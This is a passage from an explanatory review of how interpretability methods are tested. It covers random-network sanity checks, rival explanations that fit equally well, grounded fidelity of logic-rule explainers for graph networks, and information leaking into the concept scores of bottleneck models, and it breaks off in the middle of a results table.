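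It matters more whether the texts express the concepts. Thirteen annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the CV data. When a text omits a concept, the model can't respond to a change in that concept, and the measured effect will be too small.

### Would a random network pass the same test?

A good score may also come from the explanation method rather than from anything the network has learned. In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed a control in which the method is applied to an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. If the explanations look the same for both networks, they can't depend on what the trained network learned. The paper also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures that look much like saliency maps.

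Newer methods still have this problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that sparse autoencoders often get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on trained and random language models.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose making this control a formal statistical test. Their title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations and, with the standard analysis of the time, found "brain activity" that predicted social emotions. In the proposed test, researchers apply their method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised ones, then calculate

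$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 randomised networks do as well as the trained one, $p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model. They trained a linear classifier to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The classifier did better than guessing at every layer, but it was not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When they tested for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the results were significantly better than those from the randomised versions only in the middle layers.

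A random network can score well because much of the information is already in the input and survives the random layers. The evidence therefore doesn't separate what training added from what was there before training, though BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment.

The right control for a formula depends on the claim. If "red belly" is as easy to read from a random network as from the trained one, a high score for the symbol is no evidence that training produced the concept. High fidelity to a random network isn't a mistake in itself, because the formula may describe that network accurately. To test the formula's fidelity, one can shuffle the network's answers among the photographs and extract a new formula each time. The constant formula from the waterbird example would score 80% after every shuffle, so its $p$ would be 1.

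### When several explanations fit equally well

Even an explanation that passes these controls may have rivals that fit just as well. Méloux and colleagues consider this the common cause of many false findings. They describe an explanation task by three choices: which questions to ask about the network ($\mu$), which explanations to allow ($\mathcal{E}$) and how to measure errors ($D$). The error of an explanation $e$ is then

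$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

Fidelity is the special case where each question is "what is the output for this observed input?" and $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Fidelity is then $1 - L_\mu$. A task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error.

Their smallest example has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ that both copy it, and the output $A \vee B$. An explanation that includes only $A$ or only $B$ predicts every output correctly. The two are equally short, so preferring the shorter explanation doesn't decide between them. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so a deletion test makes both look unimportant. But setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation with only $B$ gets wrong. Setting $B$ to 1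 instead rules out the explanation with only $A$.

The waterbirds raise the same problem for formulas. The original photographs show only two of the four combinations of webbed feet and water, and four different rules fit them perfectly:

| Rule | Feet and water (observed) | Feet, no water | Water, no feet | Neither (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
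| Webbed feet ∧ water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Webbed feet ∨ water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Testing the network on a duck on grass and a hen beside a pond is enough to tell the candidate formulas apart. In general, if $m$ of the $2^k$ combinations of $k$ concepts occur in the data, $2^{2^k - m}$ different truth tables fit equally well. With three concepts and four observed combinations, there are 16. Barbiero and colleagues count combinations missing from the data as false, which picks one of these truth tables (for the waterbirds, "webbed feet ∧ water"), but the network's answers give no reason to prefer it.

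Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit, along with the assumptions that would narrow them down. Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. Méloux and colleagues reply that the evidence still has to single that algorithm out. They also concede that in large networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

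### Testing a logical formula

A formula makes more specific predictions than a ranking of concepts, so checking only the ranking isn't enough to test it. That check can't distinguish "crest ∧ red belly" from "crest ∨ red belly", but removing the red belly from a bird with both marks can. The network's answer should change if the AND formula is faithful and stay the same if the OR formula is.

The most informative test changes one concept at a time and compares the formula's new answer with the network's. In a concept bottleneck model, the tester can overwrite a concept's score, but this tests only the label predictor. For a formula about photographs or molecules, the tester has to alter the input itself, or at least check the formula on real examples of what its symbols stand for. Cases where the formula predicts a change are best counted separately from cases where it doesn't, because most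 alterations may leave both answers unchanged, and a constant formula would pass all of those.

None of the eight methods that Toker and colleagues compared produces a formula, but their paired texts could be used to test one, because the equations record every concept's value before and after the change. The test would have to apply the formula to all of the new values. When the nurse's gender changes from male to female, the department also changes from psychiatry to intensive care. A formula that mentions only the department may correctly predict that the model's answer changes, but someone who updated only the gender would wrongly conclude that the formula had failed.

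## Do the rules hold once their symbols are replaced by real examples?

In a formula over learned prototypes, each symbol comes with a picture of a fragment. To compute the formula's fidelity, GLGExplainer decides whether a prototype such as $P_3$ is present by measuring distances in an internal space. A reader can't measure those distances and has to look for the pictured fragment instead. If the fragment represents its cluster badly, the formula can score well but fail when a reader applies it.

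Geng and colleagues, who developed the rival method LogicXGNN, measured this gap by replacing every symbol with the fragment that users see and scoring the rules again. Tying a symbol to something observable is called grounding.

### Scoring what the reader sees

Their measure, data-grounded fidelity, works as follows:

1. Replace each symbol in the rules with its fragment.
2. For each test graph, let a matching program check which of the fragments it contains.
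3. Evaluate the rule for each class. The rules make a prediction only if exactly one of them is true. If none is true, or more than one, the graph counts as an error.
4. Compare the prediction with the network's answer and average over the graphs, with more weight on those in rarer classes.

As a formula,

$$\text{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_{G} w_{f(G)} \, \mathbb{1}[\hat y(G) = f(G)]}{\sum_{G} w_{f(G)}}$$

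where $f(G)$ is the network's class for graph $G$, $\hat y(G)$ is the class whose rule alone is true, and $w$ is the weight of a class.

Suppose a network classifies 80 molecules as harmless and 20 as mutagenic. Of the 80, 60 satisfy only the rule for "harmless", 12 satisfy neither rule and 8 satisfy both. Of the 20, 5 satisfy only the rule for "mutagenic" and 15 satisfy neither. The rules match the network's classification for 65 of the 100 molecules. If each of the 20 has a weight of 4, so that both classes count equally, the score is (60 + 4 × 5)/(80 + 4 × 20) = 50%.

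### GraphTrail's symbols

Geng and colleagues compared LogicXGNN with GLGExplainer and GraphTrail. *GraphTrail* starts from the fact that a network with $L$ layers computes a node's numbers only from nodes at most $L$ steps away. Writing out those steps gives a computation tree, with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on. Nodes with the same tree always get the same numbers. There are therefore at most as many candidate concepts as nodes, whereas the number of possible fragments grows exponentially.

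GraphTrail ranks the trees by how much each one improves the network's predictions, averaged over subsets of the other trees, much as ConceptSHAP does for concepts. It then keeps the best trees and runs an evolutionary search for a short formula that reproduces the network's answers.

A computation tree is hard to read because the same atom can appear in it several times. GraphTrail therefore shows the most common neighbourhood that produces the tree, but other neighbourhoods may produce it too. For example, a ring of three identical nodes and a ring of six such nodes produce the same tree, because every node in both has two neighbours. A symbol illustrated with a triangle may therefore also be true of hexagons. GraphTrail acknowledges this as a dilemma, since trees match the network's computation but fragments are what people can understand.

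### The scores before and after

The table gives average scores over three runs. BBBP records whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, NCI1 records whether they act against cancer, and IMDB-B contains networks of actors who appeared together in films.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, symbols | GLGExplainer, fragments | GraphTrail, symbols | GraphTrail, fragments | LogicXGNN, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
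| BAMultiShapes | 57.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 82.7% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% | 39.0% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| BBBP | 52.5% | no rules | 97.2% | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| NCI1 | 58.1% | 9.6% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| IMDB-B | 53.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 35.4% | 74.2% |

GLGExplainer's scores fell the most. They can drop below 50% because unanswered and ambiguous cases count as errors, so a score of 39% doesn't mean its rules are worse than random guessing. On Mutagenicity, one fragment in the rule for one class is part of a larger fragment in the rule for the other class, so a molecule that contains the larger fragment can satisfy both rules.

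The test creates some of this conflict. GLGExplainer assigns each piece of a graph to exactly one prototype, so a piece in the larger fragment's cluster doesn't also count as an example of the smaller fragment. Matching by containment removes that restriction. Still, someone who has only the pictures would probably make the same mistake.

Geng and colleagues added three measures for the molecules. Coverage is the share of a class that the rules still classify correctly when only fragments found in real molecules count. Stability is the number of fragments that appear in all three runs, divided by the largest number of fragments in any one run. Validity is the share of fragments that occur in the dataset.

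| Measure | Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, class 0 / class 1 | Mutagenicity | 6.1% / 75.0% | 0% / 78.5% | 80.1% / 82.6% |
| | BBBP | – | 0% / 0% | 47.9% / 98.2% |
| Stability | Mutagenicity | 40.0% | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| | BBBP | – | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Validity | Mutagenicity | 100% | 61.9% | 100% |
| | BBBP | – | 0% | 100% |

The stability figures need careful interpretation because each run also trained a new network, and a faithful explanation should change if the network does. Validity is easy to achieve, and GLGExplainer and LogicXGNN achieve it automatically because they take their fragments from real graphs. GLGExplainer's fragments for Mutagenicity are all valid, yet its grounded score is 39%.

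### How a useless rule scores 50%

GraphTrail scores 50% on BBBP because none of its fragments occurs in any molecule. Its rule for class 1 is therefore never true, and every molecule is assigned to class 0 by default, which is right for all of class 0 and wrong for all of class 1. GLGExplainer can't benefit from such a default because it has a rule for each class and gets no credit when neither is true.

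An impossible fragment doesn't always lower the score, either. "Nitro group ∨ impossible fragment" is true of the same molecules as "nitro group", and "NOT impossible fragment" is true of every molecule. This may be why GraphTrail still scored 65.9% on Mutagenicity, although more than a third of its fragments were invalid. (In their introduction, Geng and colleagues give 66% as its score *before* grounding and write that not one fragment was valid, but their own tables contradict both statements.)

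A programming error causes many of the invalid fragments. GraphTrail's code takes the atoms from one list and the structure from another and assumes that both are in the same order. When they aren't, the drawing shows the wrong atoms, such as a hydrogen atom in a ring. A comment in the code marks this assumption as incorrect. The error doesn't affect the formula over computation trees, so the fall from 97.2% to 50.0% on BBBP may be mostly due to the drawings. This matters when judging whether GraphTrail's approach works, but it doesn't help a chemist who is given the drawings.

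LogicXGNN's reported fidelity of 85.3% on BBBP is hard to reconcile with its coverage. Its rules covered 47.9% of class 0 and 98.2% of class 1, which average 73.0%. If coverage and fidelity count the same molecules, class 1 must have about three quarters of the weight in the 85.3%. A rule that puts everything in class 0 would then score about 25%, not the 50% reported for GraphTrail. Whatever the explanation, the 85.3% hides the fact that LogicXGNN's rules did not cover more than half of class 0.

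A perfect score can also be uninformative. Geng and colleagues report 100% for LogicXGNN on two other kinds of network trained on BAMultiShapes, but those networks were only 47.5% accurate, presumably because they gave every graph the same answer. A rule that always gives that answer would score 100%.

### How LogicXGNN builds and grounds its symbols

LogicXGNN calls its symbols predicates. Each one combines the shape of a node's neighbourhood with a pattern of activations:

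1. The network being explained averages the final activations of all nodes in a graph and classifies the graph from the averages. LogicXGNN trains a decision tree to predict the network's answers from the same averages. The tree selects a few informative activations and a threshold for each.
2. For every node, LogicXGNN computes a code (a hash) for the shape of the neighbourhood that can influence it, ignoring the types of atom. It also records which of the selected activations exceed their thresholds at that node. The code and the on/off pattern together form a predicate.
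3. A predicate is true of a graph if it is true of at least one node. A second decision tree learns to predict the network's answer from the predicates, and its branches become the rules. Every graph ends up in exactly one branch, so the rules never conflict or leave a graph out.
4. To ground predicates that have the same shape but different activation patterns, further decision trees learn to tell them apart by the atoms and bonds at each position. Positions that the shape's symmetry makes interchangeable count as one.

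The paper gives a small example with a one-layer network and a threshold of 0.18. Two predicates have the same shape, but the grounding step finds that the central node is type A in one and type B in the other. A third predicate has a unique shape, a node with two edges. The final rule for class 1 is "some node has exactly two edges", which anyone can check.

Rules for real molecules are harder to read. One BBBP predicate is true of a certain shape if one group of positions contains exactly one oxygen atom and another has at least one carbon–oxygen bond. It is also true if the first group contains no oxygen and the second has at least two carbon–oxygen bonds and no carbon–nitrogen bonds. LogicXGNN shows the five most common fragments alongside such a rule, which should help.

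### Are the predicates concepts?

These predicates are precise, but they don't always correspond to units that a chemist would use. In a network with two layers, for example, the shape of the neighbourhood around a nitro group's nitrogen atom depends on what the group is attached to. If it is attached to a benzene ring, the carbon next to the nitrogen has two other neighbours. If it is attached to a simple carbon chain, that carbon has three. LogicXGNN therefore needs at least two predicates for what a chemist would call a nitro group. The distinction may be useful, since chemists list nitro groups on aromatic rings as a separate warning sign for mutations, but LogicXGNN would make it even if chemists didn't and the network treated both cases alike.

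The predicates for BAMultiShapes are numbered up to at least 4,495, although the dataset has only three meaningful shapes. With the second decision tree limited to five levels, the rules for class 0 have ten clauses.

Geng and colleagues interpret two combinations in the rules for class 1, $p_{52} \wedge p_{55}$ and $p_{280} \wedge p_{113}$, as "house ∧ wheel" and "wheel ∧ grid". The rules don't support the second interpretation, because they contain two clauses that are identical except that one includes $p_{113}$ and the other $\neg p_{113}$. Together they reduce to a clause without $p_{113}$, so $p_{113}$ doesn't affect the answer.

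They also count it in LogicXGNN's favour that a ten-level tree recovers the dataset's true rule in full. But the network was only 80.5% accurate on this dataset, so a faithful explanation of the network should differ from the true rule.

### Do the trees describe the network?

LogicXGNN stays closer to the network than GLGExplainer, because its predicates use the network's own activations, while GLGExplainer's concepts come from a separately trained network. The rules are still a surrogate for the network, and other decision trees might fit its outputs equally well. Geng and colleagues call the predicates "model-faithful" by design, but they don't test this by changing an activation or an atom and comparing the rules' new answers with the network's.

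The rules also differ from the network in that the network averages over all nodes, whereas a rule tests whether at least one node of a certain kind exists. With a threshold of 0.18, for example, a graph whose nodes have activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 has an average above the threshold (0.27), while a graph with 0.3, 0, 0 and 0 has an average below it (0.075). Both contain a node above the threshold, so a predicate based on that activation can be true of both graphs even if the network treats them differently.

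The number of matching nodes affects the network's average, but the predicates don't encode it. *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, describes a rule-based classifier that does count matches. Replacing the counts with "present" or "absent" lowered the decision-tree version's accuracy on a protein dataset from 72.9% to 66.7%. This shows that counts can matter for a task, though not that a particular network uses them.

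Another weakness is that LogicXGNN learns its rules only from training graphs that the network classifies correctly. Even so, its rules for NCI1 match the network's answers (73.8%) more often than the true labels (63.6%). The network was 70.6% accurate, so by the calculation used earlier for GLGExplainer, the rules repeat roughly two thirds of its mistakes. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the rules follow the network.

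### Was the comparison fair?

The developers of LogicXGNN, the winning method, designed the measure and ran the comparison. They used the official code and consulted the developers of both rivals, but they reported LogicXGNN's best results across several tree depths and left the rivals at their default settings.

The matching rules favour LogicXGNN more directly. A GLGExplainer or GraphTrail symbol is true only if the graph contains the one fragment in its picture, whereas a LogicXGNN predicate is true if the graph contains a matching fragment or satisfies the learned grounding rule. LogicXGNN's advantage may therefore come from its predicates or from the looser matching. Scoring LogicXGNN by fragments alone would help separate these two possibilities, as would learning grounding rules for GLGExplainer's clusters.

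Using one fragment to represent each cluster is also a strict reading of a prototype, since people are supposed to generalise from it. Someone who sees a nitro group with two carbon atoms attached may recognise a nitro group in other surroundings, but the matching program finds a match only when the carbons are present too. However, the studies with bird prototypes showed that people may not generalise as the network does.

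The direct test would be to show people several examples of each symbol, ask them which new graphs contain it, and evaluate the formula on their answers. Geng and colleagues ran no study with people, arguing that judging molecules takes expertise and that laypeople may find a chemically wrong explanation clear. That argument supports recruiting chemists, but it is a weak reason to leave readers out of a measure meant to reflect what they see.

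### Evidence from other groups

GraphTrail had already run a similar test on GLGExplainer in 2024. It replaced each prototype with the closest fragment and checked whether the graphs contained that fragment. Fidelity fell from 0.48 to 0.00 on BAMultiShapes, from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity and from 0.57 to 0.49 on NCI1. Two groups, both with rival methods, have now found that GLGExplainer's rules get worse when fragments replace the symbols. They disagree about how much worse, since Geng and colleagues measured 31% on BAMultiShapes and under 10% on NCI1. The groups explained different networks, and GLGExplainer's results vary a lot between runs.

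Neither group could reproduce the fidelity of 0.96 that Azzolin and colleagues had reported for the symbols on BAMultiShapes. *GraphTrail* suggests one reason the original scores on Mutagenicity may be too high: the code for the local explainer leaves out training molecules that contain neither a nitro nor an amine group, which steers the explainer towards the expected answer. *GraphTrail* also found that random members of the same cluster were often dissimilar, so a single fragment couldn't represent the cluster well.

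Neither Azzolin and colleagues nor GraphTrail's developers appear to have published a reply to LogicXGNN. According to Geng and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues confirmed in correspondence that their own results were hard to reproduce consistently. GraphTrail's developers confirmed that invalid fragments occur and said they had redrawn the ones in their paper by hand.

Later papers provide little independent confirmation. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* copies the scores of all three methods from Geng and colleagues and reports 89.0% on BAMultiShapes for its own method, TreeX. TreeX detects concepts by clustering the network's activations, so its measure is a score on symbols, which data-grounded fidelity was designed to replace, although the paper describes the two measures as equivalent.

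Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, ran LogicXGNN themselves on networks that classify single nodes instead of whole graphs. Their own method reached up to 30.2% higher fidelity with up to 83.8% fewer rules. This comparison also comes from the developers of a rival method, and Geng and colleagues had only outlined how to extend LogicXGNN to such networks. The comparison doesn't show whether other researchers could reproduce LogicXGNN's scores on whole graphs.

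## Do concept scores carry only the concepts they are named after?

People name and label a concept bottleneck model's concepts before training starts, so nobody has to work out afterwards what "red belly" refers to, as they would with pictured fragments. But the label predictor receives the concept's score, a number such as 0.83, which can depend on much more than the bird's belly. How much more depends partly on how the model learns.

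### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept encoder $g$ and the label predictor $f$:

- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the labelled concepts, and $f$ learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. Only after training does $f$ receive the encoder's scores.
- In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its scores.
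- In joint training, both learn at the same time by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error on the class and $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$. If $\lambda$ is close to 0, the concept errors hardly affect training and the model becomes an ordinary network. If $\lambda$ is very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

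An independently trained predictor is trained only on 0s and 1s, so it can't learn to use information in the decimals of a score. A sequentially trained predictor can use any extra information the scores happen to contain. Joint training also adjusts the encoder to reduce the class error, which puts useful information into the scores. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds, which may partly explain why their joint model identified more of them correctly than the other two did.

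### Correcting a concept by hand

A radiologist can simply overwrite the score of an x-ray concept. Concept interventions are more complicated in the sequential and joint bird models, because their predictors receive logits, which are unbounded numbers that a further function would convert into probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who identifies the wing's colour determines the values of both "red wing" and "black wing".

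Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts lowered the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but it did best once all ten concepts had their true values. But one joint model, trained with a low $\lambda$, got slightly worse when it received the true concept values, apparently because its predictor had learned to use scores that meant something other than their names.

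### How decimals can pass on the answer

Leakage is information in a concept score beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a model has to tell lake thrushes from pond thrushes, another invented species, and that males of both species have red bellies and females pale ones. The pond thrush photographs happen to be darker, which makes the encoder a little less certain about them:

| Bird | Red belly (true label) | Score | Rounded score |
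|---|---|---|---|
| Lake thrush, male | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lake thrush, female | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pond thrush, male | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pond thrush, female | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Every concept value is correct after rounding. Belly colour does not help tell the species apart, but a predictor that answers "lake thrush" for scores above 0.85 or below 0.15 is always right.

Mutual information measures this. The entropy $H(B) = -\sum_b p(b) \log_2 p(b)$ is the uncertainty about $B$ in bits, and $I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces it. If the four kinds of bird are equally common, the uncertainty about the species is 1 bit. The true label removes none of it and the score removes all of it. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the leakage of the task into concept $i$, and the leakage between concepts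 $i$ and $j$, as

$$T_i = \frac{\big[\,I(s_i; Y) - I(c_i; Y)\,\big]_+}{H(Y)} \qquad\qquad K_{ij} = \frac{\big[\,I(s_i; s_j) - I(c_i; c_j)\,\big]_+}{\sqrt{H(s_i)\,H(s_j)}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score, $c_i$ the true label and $Y$ the class, and the brackets $[\ ]_+$ turn negative values into 0. In the example, the task leakage is $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value. Now add a second concept, "spotted wings", which is true of every lake thrush and no pond thrush, and give it perfect scores of 1 and 0. The belly's colour is unrelated to the spots, but the belly's score reveals them. The score takes four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the leakage between the two concepts is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1} \approx 0.71$.

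Moreau and colleagues found a concept score that carried extra information in a model that sorts illustrated news articles into Sports, Music, Food and Technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for Sports, as expected. But it also separated the other three classes from each other, although there is no reason for food articles to involve more or less athletics than music articles. They added an estimate of task leakage to the training loss, and later in training the scores for those three classes nearly merged. In a separate comparison, the extra term lowered task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Of the four models they compared, only their complete model kept improving as they corrected more concepts.

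The "true" concept values in that experiment came from other networks, which scored how well each article and picture matched the name of a concept. Low leakage therefore means that the scores contain little more information than those values, which may themselves be wrong. The measure also compares only the amount of information, not its content. If a "red belly" score misses half of the red bellies but responds to water in the background, the loss and the gain can cancel out, giving a leakage of zero.

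### What the formula leaves out

A logical formula uses only the rounded scores. In the thrush example, its truth table has two rows, "red belly" and "no red belly", and each row covers as many lake thrushes as pond thrushes. Any formula is therefore right for half of the birds. Since the network is right for all of them, the formula also agrees with the network on half.

The detail lost in rounding is usually about the concept, such as how heavily spotted a wing is, but here it has nothing to do with bellies. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones. That would restore the agreement, because a symbol for "score above 0.85 or below 0.15" identifies the lake thrushes perfectly, but the new symbol wouldn't describe a belly.

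### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Koh and colleagues' own paper contains a warning that encoders pick up more than the named concepts. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models coped better than an ordinary network, which misidentified 63% of the birds, but the independent model still got 48% wrong, twice its usual rate. Its predictor had learned from true concept labels alone, so the background could only have affected it through the encoder's scores. (Some of the increase may simply mean that pasted birds are harder to recognise.)

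Espinosa Zarlenga summarises further evidence that soon followed. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. That year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let a label predictor use information about other concepts or the class. Raman and colleagues later found that the scores may not respect locality, meaning that a concept's score can depend on parts of the picture where the concept doesn't appear.

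Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace all of this to the training objective. It rewards each score for predicting its concept but never penalises it for containing other information, so in principle one score could encode the whole picture. They add a third term to the loss, weighted by $\gamma$, to make each score predictable from its concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the score (before its conversion to a probability) towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The male lake thrush and the male pond thrush would then get nearly the same score.

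To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the pictures out of the list of concepts. They then estimated what share of the uncertainty about an omitted property $N$ the scores remove beyond what the true concepts remove. This share is $I(N; Z \mid C)/H(N)$, where $Z$ is the scores and $C$ the true concepts. MPI3D shows a robot arm with an object, Shapes3D shows simple shapes in a coloured room, and CIFAR-10 and AwA2 contain photographs, many of animals. The last column in each half of the table shows results for the highest $\gamma$.

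| Dataset | Leaked: ordinary network | Leaked: bottleneck | Leaked: with remedy | Task accuracy: bottleneck | Task accuracy: with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

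The concepts in the two artificial datasets carry little information about the object's shape, which the models had to predict. The ordinary bottleneck models still recognised it almost perfectly, so they must have used information beyond the named concepts. Their scores even contained information about properties irrelevant to the task, such as the object's vertical position. The remedy removed all of this extra information, and accuracy collapsed, which Almudévar and colleagues regard as the honest result. The results on photographs are less clear, because the bird scores leaked little to begin with and the remedy hardly reduced the leakage on CIFAR-10.

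In the same experiment, two other models pass only yes-or-no concepts to the predictor, and both reached 24.2% accuracy on MPI3D. If a formula over rounded concepts can't do much better, it can agree with the ordinary bottleneck model, which is right 99.9% of the time, on at most about 24% of the pictures.

### Bottlenecks added to a finished network

A post hoc concept bottleneck model keeps an existing network fixed and computes concept scores from its activations, usually as weighted sums. It then feeds the scores to a newly trained classifier. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept scores with random, meaningless weighted sums of the activations. Accuracy rose with the number of random "concepts" and approached that of the original network. On several datasets, models with real concepts were only slightly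 more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

The reason is that enough weighted sums determine the original activations. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two arbitrary scores, $s_1 = a_1 + 2a_2$ and $s_2 = 3a_1 + a_2$. Then

$$a_1 = \frac{2s_2 - s_1}{5}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{3s_1 - s_2}{5}$$

For scores of 4 and 7, the activations must have been 2 and 1. The new classifier can therefore undo the sums and apply the network's own last layer. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, but they tend to vary together. If they all lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, $m$ random scores are almost certainly enough to recover them exactly. If they lie on a curved $m$-dimensional surface, the number of scores needed grows roughly in proportion to $m$ and only with the logarithm of the number of activations.

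High accuracy is thus no evidence that the concepts mean anything, and Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for errors in the scores themselves. One source of error is a shift between datasets. A bottleneck may learn "striped" from a separate collection of labelled pictures, and stripes on fabric can produce different activations from stripes on a bird. The other is systematic mistakes in labels from vision-language models, which are networks that relate pictures to text. If such a model reports a boat wherever it detects water, the "boat" score learns to respond to water. Random mistakes do much less damage because they don't favour any particular feature. In the derivation, the true labels $c^*_k$ and the substitute labels $\tilde c_k$ lead to the same solution if

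$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_k(x) - c^*_k(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

for every concept $k$ and activation $f_j$, which means that the labelling errors are unrelated to anything the network represents.

They measured both effects on Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures. Each picture in the task shows one object, whose shape, colour and texture determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. They trained one classifier on the concept scores as usual. For comparison, they applied the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

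| Source of the concept labels | Concept values correct | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% of them changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (vision-language model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
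| Grounding DINO (detects objects named in text) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier hid all of these failures. With Grounding DINO's labels, 85% of the concept values were right, but the correct rule was barely better than guessing (3%). Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector can miss many of those present and still be right most of the time. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and struggled with geometric shapes on a white background, so the result may be unusually bad. Elements is also a toy dataset, chosen because its true concepts are known.

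For real tasks, where those are usually unknown, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two collections of pictures apart. If it succeeds easily, the concepts probably won't transfer. On Elements, this estimate of the shift correlated at above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. Their measure of systematic labelling errors is less convincing. It needs true labels, and it ranks Grounding DINO best of the three labelling models, even though the correct rule did worst with Grounding DINO's concepts.

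A correct concept score can also leak information beyond the concept it is named after. In the first row of the table, every concept value is correct, but a separate test showed that the trained classifier used additional information from the scores.

### The case for leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. For example, a model can't recognise reptiles reliably if nobody labelled scales. When the list is incomplete, the picture $X$ contains information about the class $Y$ that the labelled concepts $C$ lack, so the mutual information $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is above zero. A model whose scores contain only the named concepts can't use this information, and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives.

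He calls leakage benign if one can split each concept's representation into a part $\bar C_i$ for the concept and a remainder $R_i$ that meet two conditions:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \qquad\qquad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency, on the left, means that the remainders together hold everything useful that the labelled concepts lack. Localisation, on the right, means that whatever concept $i$ adds about the class is in its own part, so a person who changes that part changes the right thing. (Here $\hat C_{-i}$ stands for the representations of all the other concepts, and $C_{-i}$ for their true labels.)

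To encourage this, he adds a training term, $L_{int}$, which is the error on the class after every labelled concept has been set to its true value. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this term maximises sufficiency. The term doesn't enforce localisation, but he expects localisation to emerge because networks tend to learn the simplest solution. As evidence, he trained a network with this term but without teaching it any concepts. The neurons he had assigned to concepts still came to track them. A bird with the concept got a higher activation than a bird without it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

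His main experiment used only 22 of the bird concepts. He compared a hybrid model with an independently trained bottleneck model that had only the 22 concept scores. The hybrid had those 22 scores, 500 unnamed activations, and the new training term.

| | Hybrid | Independent |
|---|---|---|
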